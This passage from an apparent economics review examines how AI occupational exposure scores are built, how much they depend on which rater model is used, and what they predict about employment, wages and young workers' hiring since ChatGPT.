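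The three scores agree somewhat better on pay. All of them rise with salary, the AIOE most steeply and Webb's only modestly. The GPT score also rises with the preparation a job requires, but not at the highest of O\*NET's five levels. By β, more than half of the tasks are exposed for 34.5 percent of workers in occupations at the fourth level, which need considerable preparation, and for 26 percent at the fifth. Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs that depend on writing and programming score higher, while those that depend on science and critical thinking score lower.

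### AI exposure or cognitive work?

Rai argues that the AIOE and the GPT score mostly measure how cognitive a job is. If he is right, their agreement is weak evidence that they measure exposure to AI. He compared each score with an index of cognitive ability, an index of manual ability and a standard index of routine work. The AIOE had a correlation of 0.85 with the cognitive index and −0.91 with the manual one, and the GPT score had correlations of 0.70 and −0.83. Both scores were only weakly related to routine work.

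He also found that a single underlying factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation among the ten AI applications in the AIOE, so the jobs exposed to AI in chess are nearly the same as those exposed to AI in translation. This fits the remark by Felten and colleagues that nearly all the applications relate most strongly to cognitive abilities.

His most telling result is that jobs with high AIOE or GPT scores pay more, but among jobs with similar cognitive content, those with higher scores pay less. Controlling for routine work instead hardly changes the positive link between scores and pay. Webb's score has a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive content, and its modest link to wages doesn't reverse when cognitive content is held constant.

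An accurate score should correlate highly with cognitive work, because language models process text. It should rank a paralegal above a roofer, for example. But when an economist uses the score to explain what happened to paralegals, anything else that affected desk jobs in the same years, such as remote work, could look like an effect of AI. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, found a correlation of 0.54 between exposure to language models and whether people could do the job from home.

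Rai sensibly recommends that studies control for cognitive content, but doing so leaves little variation in the AIOE from which to estimate an effect. The manual index alone accounts for about 83 percent of the variation in that score (0.91 squared). The criticism is weaker for the GPT score, where the cognitive index accounts for about half of the variation.

A score can be unrelated to cognitive work because it captures something specific to AI or because it captures very little, so none of this shows that Webb's score is the better measure of AI. Rai notes that nobody has established that the score is valid. The test on robots and software doesn't establish it either, because it covered different patents and jobs.

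### What happens when another model does the rating

A further problem with the GPT score is that it may depend on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou rubric and the same O\*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models, and pairs of models agreed on 57 to 73 percent of the labels.

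Yin says in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, for example, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The models also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives. These disagreements change which workers count as more exposed, whereas a model that was simply stricter than another would keep the jobs in the same order and preserve most comparisons between workers.

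Yin and colleagues then used the ratings to estimate effects on employment. For individual workers, the size of the estimate varied 2.4-fold depending on the model. For counties, switching models changed the estimate from a statistically significant loss to a gain that wasn't significant. The second estimate is compatible with no effect or a small loss, so the two results are less contradictory than they look. Still, a researcher would have reported job losses using one model and no clear effect using another.

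They also object that the method is circular, because it uses the technology under study to measure that technology's own reach. Eloundou and her coauthors have a partial answer, since they treated the human ratings as their main results and warned that neither set of labels was the truth. But later users often choose the GPT-4 ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses the GPT-4 version of β and leaves out the human one.

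Other rubrics have given much more consistent results. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Gemini 3.8 Flash's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of both GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, although GLM-5.3 gave higher scores overall. The fourteen models in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* also agreed closely about exposure to language models.

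Ratings by models therefore don't have to be as unstable as Yin and her coauthors found. The instability may come partly from a vague question, which requires a model to predict what software somebody could build. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about what accountants do.

In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin argues for keeping exposure scores and reporting a range across models. A range would help readers of a single study, though it wouldn't tell them which end is closer to the truth.

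### Using 2023 ratings in 2026

When the raters labeled tasks for the GPT score, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models, and the rubric counted image tools only as additional software. The rubric that Mouchel and colleagues wrote in 2026 describes a system that can plan, browse the web and use ordinary office programs through the worker's own account, so a task that needed custom software in 2023 may no longer need it.

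Eloundou and colleagues warned that their ratings could change as models improved. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, find that policy analysts tend to leave out such warnings when they reuse the numbers. They describe the ratings as a record of particular systems at a particular time, matched to a list of American occupations. The E2 label makes the score somewhat slower to go out of date, because it covers tasks that depend on software not yet built. But a fixed β still counts those tasks at half weight after the software exists.

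The AIOE is also dated. Its ten AI applications come from a project that Felten and colleagues described in 2021 as less active since 2017. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* uses this score too, five years after the score was published.

Some newer measures also depend on old ratings. Anthropic's score of observed AI use draws on people's conversations with its model Claude, but a task counts only if its 2023 β rating was at least 0.5. Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task GPT-4 labeled E0 in 2023 can't count as exposed, however much people use Claude for it. This measure is therefore not a fully independent check on the GPT score.

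Northwestern University quotes Yin and her coauthors warning against updating the scores by simply giving the old rubric to a new model. If accountants' exposure rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the cause could be better AI or the new model rating more generously. To tell these apart, researchers would need the same model to rate the tasks' exposure twice, once to a 2023 system and once to a current one.

Mouchel and colleagues use seven models with downloadable weights, which reduces dependence on any one rater and lets other researchers rerun the models later. They give the models recent news and research about AI, and publish scores with and without an adjustment toward observed use of Claude. The adjusted scores classify more workers as exposed than the 2023 ratings do if only E1 tasks count, but fewer if E2 tasks count half.

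A job's α can rise while its β falls. Suppose the ten-task job from earlier had three E1 tasks and four E2 tasks in 2023, and now has four E1 tasks and one E2 task. Its α rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but its β falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Whether the job has become more exposed since 2023 therefore depends on the weight given to E2.

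## What the scores predict about employment in the age of AI

### Three scores and one set of job postings

Economists tested exposure scores against hiring data well before ChatGPT. Acemoglu and colleagues used nearly all online job postings in the United States for 2007 and for 2010 to 2018. They calculated each workplace's exposure to AI from its mix of occupations from 2010 to 2012, then examined its later postings. They excluded technology and professional services firms, which mostly supply AI to others.

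They repeated the exercise with three scores: an early version of Felten's, Webb's, and an index of "suitability for machine learning" by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock. The results depended on the score:

| What more exposed workplaces did | Felten | Webb | Suitability for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised more AI jobs | Yes | Yes | Less clearly |
| Changed the skills they asked for | Yes | Yes | Less clearly |
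| Advertised fewer other jobs | Yes, in every test | Yes, in most tests | Not reliably |

Acemoglu and his coauthors gave more weight to Felten's and Webb's scores because these better identified the workplaces that hired AI specialists. This is sensible because a score that doesn't track AI use is unlikely to reveal its effects. The agreement between the two scores' results is also fairly informative, because Webb's score is almost uncorrelated with the later version of Felten's.

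Their model shows why hiring could have gone either way. If AI takes over some of a workplace's tasks, the change in its other employment is approximately

$$\Delta \log \ell = \bigl[-1+(\varepsilon\rho-1)\,\pi\bigr]\times \text{exposure}.$$

Here exposure is the share of the workplace's tasks that AI can do, $\pi$ is how much cheaper AI does them, $\rho$ is how much of the cost saving reaches customers as lower prices, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly sales respond to price. The −1 is the work that AI takes over, and the rest is the extra work that comes from cheaper production. Suppose AI can do 10 percent of the tasks at a 30 percent saving, the firm passes on the whole saving, and a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 3 percent. Other employment then falls by about 4 percent. It would rise only if the saving were more than 50 percent. The drop in job postings therefore suggests that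 the savings from AI in the 2010s were too small to make up for the lost tasks.

But when the researchers compared whole occupations or industries, they found no detectable relationship between exposure and employment or wages. They concluded that AI was still too small relative to the American labor market to have a visible effect beyond the hiring of AI specialists.

### Mean exposure and concentration

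Another explanation, from Hampole and colleagues, is that AI can have large effects that offset one another, and an average score captures only one of them. They measure exposure for each occupation in each firm, using what the firm's employees say they have built with AI.

The data on how firms use AI come from résumés on LinkedIn. Patents would miss much of this information, because many business uses of AI combine standard algorithms with a firm's private data, which is hard to patent. A language model extracted more than a million uses from about 500,000 job descriptions of people who develop AI for their employers. One JPMorgan employee's résumé, for example, yielded "forecast risk and fraud" in auto, card and home lending.

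Résumés don't show AI that firms buy from outside. Even so, across combinations of sector and firm size, the share of firms that appear to use AI has a correlation of 0.9 with the share in a Census Bureau survey. This is good evidence that the method finds the right kinds of firms, but it doesn't test whether the method links AI to the right tasks.

To make that link, Hampole and her coauthors compare each AI use with each O\*NET task, using embeddings, and count the closest 5 percent of pairs as related. A task's exposure $\xi_j$ is the share of the firm's AI uses that relate to it. For an occupation they then calculate

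$$\mu=\sum_j \omega_j\,\xi_j, \qquad c=\sum_j \omega_j\,(\xi_j-\mu)^2,$$

where $\omega_j$ is the importance of task $j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The mean exposure is $\mu$, and the concentration $c$ is the variance of exposure across tasks. They multiply both by the logarithm of one plus the firm's number of AI uses, so that a firm with many uses counts for more.

Two jobs with four equally important tasks show the difference:

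| | Exposure of the four tasks | Mean | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Job B | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

For job B, the variance is (0.6² + 3 × 0.2²) ÷ 4 = 0.12. Only the worker in job B can shift effort to unaffected tasks. By this measure, telemarketers and sales managers have similar mean exposure to AI that automates customer service, but the sales managers' exposure is more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

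The researchers also tested whether AI replaces labor in the exposed tasks by comparing tasks within the same occupation, firm and year. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher, job postings mentioned the related skills about 2 percent less over the next five years. The effect is small, but it supports treating this kind of exposure as labor-saving.

For whole occupations, the effects were much larger. A one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 percent. Both estimates use instruments, with the university hiring networks predicting how much AI a firm adopts and AI uses at other firms predicting which tasks it affects. Without instruments, the estimates are smaller, at 5.7 to 8.7 percent for the mean and 1.3 to 1.9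 percent for concentration. They have the same signs, so the direction of the effects is better established than their size. Hampole and her coauthors attribute the difference in size to errors in measuring exposure.

The net effect is small for two reasons. First, jobs with high mean exposure also tend to have concentrated exposure. The correlation is about 0.67, so a job with one standard deviation more mean exposure has, on average, 0.67 standard deviations more concentration, which reduces the loss from 14.5 to about 9.5 percent. Second, the most exposed jobs tend to be in firms that adopt AI, and one standard deviation more adoption raised a firm's employment growth by 6.8 percentage points over five years.

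Mean exposure alone would have cut the best-paid jobs' share of total employment by about 7 percent over five years. With the other two effects included, their share rose by about 3 percent. For the middle 60 percent of jobs by pay, the net effect was close to zero. Food preparation and serving lost 4.6 percent, more than the 2.2 percent lost by business and financial occupations. A score built only from an occupation's tasks could not have predicted this, because AI hardly touches food preparation and serving tasks. Those jobs declined because restaurants and similar employers rarely adopt AI and grew more slowly than firms that did.

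These are all shifts between jobs, and the method can't show whether AI raised or lowered employment overall. It also covers only publicly traded firms. The data end in 2023, before firms widely adopted language models, so they mostly describe machine learning for uses such as forecasting and fraud detection.

### A forecast based on two centuries of patents

Liu and colleagues apply the same two measures to patents going back to the nineteenth century. Because the first DOT appeared in 1939, they had a language model with web search write a list of tasks for every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. The lists for 1940, 1980 and 2010 were close to the official descriptions. The lists for decades before 1940 are harder to trust because there is no official catalog to compare them with.

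As with AI, higher mean exposure to earlier technologies reduced an occupation's employment, and concentration of that exposure partly offset the loss. Over the twentieth century, new technology shifted employment toward occupations whose workers were more educated, better paid and more often women. Exposure of manual tasks was consistently associated with job losses, while exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with job gains at first and with losses after the 1960s, as computers spread.

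Liu and his coauthors can't rely on patents in the same way to predict AI's future effects, because the technology and its effects are still developing. Instead, they assume that AI will automate cognitive tasks that don't require much experience, much as machines once took over manual tasks. Their model predicts a reversal, with employment shifting toward occupations whose workers are less educated, lower paid and more often male. It predicts that employment in high-education occupations will fall by about 0.65 percent a year relative to low-education ones, or by 1.21 percent with the Eloundou scores.

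The choice of score nearly doubles the predicted effect but doesn't change its direction. That agreement only weakly supports the forecast, because both versions assume that AI takes exposed tasks away from workers, which Eloundou and her coauthors never claimed. The effect of exposure can also change sign from one era to the next, as it did for cognitive tasks.

In comments on the paper, Kerr raised robotics and the limits of viewing jobs as sets of tasks, both of which affect the forecast. If AI also makes robots much better at manual work, less-educated workers could lose the advantage the model predicts for them. Any forecast based on today's tasks will also miss changes in how firms organize work.

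The prediction also conflicts with what Hampole and her coauthors found for 2014 to 2023, when the best-paid jobs gained slightly from AI on balance. Part of that gain came from the growth of firms that adopted AI. Liu and his coauthors can't observe adoption by individual firms, so they have less evidence on how much such growth might protect educated workers.

### Unemployment since ChatGPT

Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, looked for early effects of AI on employment in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* (2025). Using mainly the AIOE, they divided workers in a large government survey into five groups by exposure. From 2022 to early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Highly exposed workers also weren't leaving the labor force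 or moving to less exposed occupations more often than before.

They then repeated the analysis with four other scores: the human and GPT-4 versions of the Eloundou score, Webb's score, and one by Andrea Eisfeldt and coauthors, who had GPT-3.5 rate tasks. The results were broadly similar, except with the two scores that came from language models. Unemployment among the most exposed workers rose relative to other workers by about 0.2 points with the GPT-4 ratings and about 0.3 points with the GPT-3.5 ratings.

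Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe these differences as very small, and the differences don't change the conclusion that large job losses had not occurred by early 2025. But a comparison of unemployment rates can easily miss a slowdown in hiring. Someone who doesn't get a first job as a programmer may take other work or return to school, and never be counted as an unemployed programmer.

### Young workers

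The best-known evidence of a hiring slowdown comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month using records from the payroll company ADP. Their main exposure score is the GPT-4 version of β. They found no widespread job losses through June 2026, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while growing by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

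The gap came from less hiring, not from more layoffs or resignations. It was still growing, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with five other scores: suitability for machine learning, the AIOE, its versions for language and for images, and a score based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. With each, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent. None of the five uses patents, however. The AIOE and the GPT score also both largely track how much cognitive work an occupation involves, so their agreement doesn't rule out another cause of the decline.

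What the researchers control for matters more than the score. The table shows employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with records since 2018:

| Control | Difference in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points* |
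| All three | −8.0 points* |

\* Not statistically different from zero at the 5 percent level.

Accounting for education halves the estimate. If young graduates' prospects worsened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is closer to the effect of AI. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors treat the two numbers as a range and don't claim that either is the effect of AI. The exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic, but by late 2022 they had fallen roughly back to their earlier position, so the later decline isn't just a return to normal.

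The size of the gap may also be particular to these firms. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where it wasn't clearly different from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore strongest in white-collar industries.

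Average base pay changed little in the payroll data, but what employers pay for can change even when the average doesn't. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) used the AIOE to compare wages in the most and least exposed quarters of occupations. After ChatGPT came out, the pay gain from an extra year of schooling, previously about 7.5 log points, fell by 0.55 log points in the most exposed jobs relative to the least exposed. The gain from an extra year of experience rose for people early in their careers and fell for those with 25 years of experience. This fits the idea that AI makes textbook knowledge less scarce, but the paper used only one exposure score.

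### Combining exposure with observed use

A high GPT score shows where a language model could save time, but workers may not use it there. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, build the Anthropic score mentioned earlier by combining β with records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. To count, a task must meet the minimum β rating and come up often enough in work-related use of Claude. Automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a worker gets half. They then average across tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

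By β, language models could help with 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but by the new, adjusted measure, Claude covers only 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have a score of zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear increase in unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. Their test could detect a relative increase of about 1 percentage point, so it can rule out a white-collar recession but not the 0.2-point rise that Eckhardt and Goldschlag found with β. They also found that workers aged 22 to 25 became 14 percent less likely to start a job in a highly exposed occupation, with no such drop among older workers. That result is barely statistically significant, but it comes from a national survey and is consistent with the payroll records.

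Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their score with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points more coverage an occupation had, whereas β alone had no relationship with the projections. This is only modest support for adding data on use, because the projections are themselves forecasts, and they say past ones predicted little better than extending existing trends.

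The result also depends on whose AI use the data record. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4 percent of American jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of use through business software. When they reweighted the Massenkoff–McCrory score to match the workforce, its link with projected growth shrank from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

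Yin and Ogut also rebuilt the score with ten sets of usage data and estimated its relationship with employment since 2022. The estimates varied by a factor of 1.9, and data on consumer and business use of Claude gave estimates with opposite signs. After reweighting, the estimate based on Claude fell by 93 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the estimate based on Copilot fell by 42 percent and remained significant. Usage data can therefore make a score less hypothetical, but can also make it depend on one company's customers.

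Brynjolfsson and his coauthors partly avoid this problem by measuring, for each occupation, the share of conversations in which Claude does the task for the user. A large number of programmers on the platform therefore doesn't by itself raise the programmers' score. Young workers' employment fell by 9.8 percent for each standard deviation of this share, or by 8.4 percent with later data that include business use. Their employment didn't decline significantly in occupations where people mainly used Claude to assist their own work. The tasks people bring to Claude may still differ from those their colleagues do, and reweighting by occupation can't correct for that.
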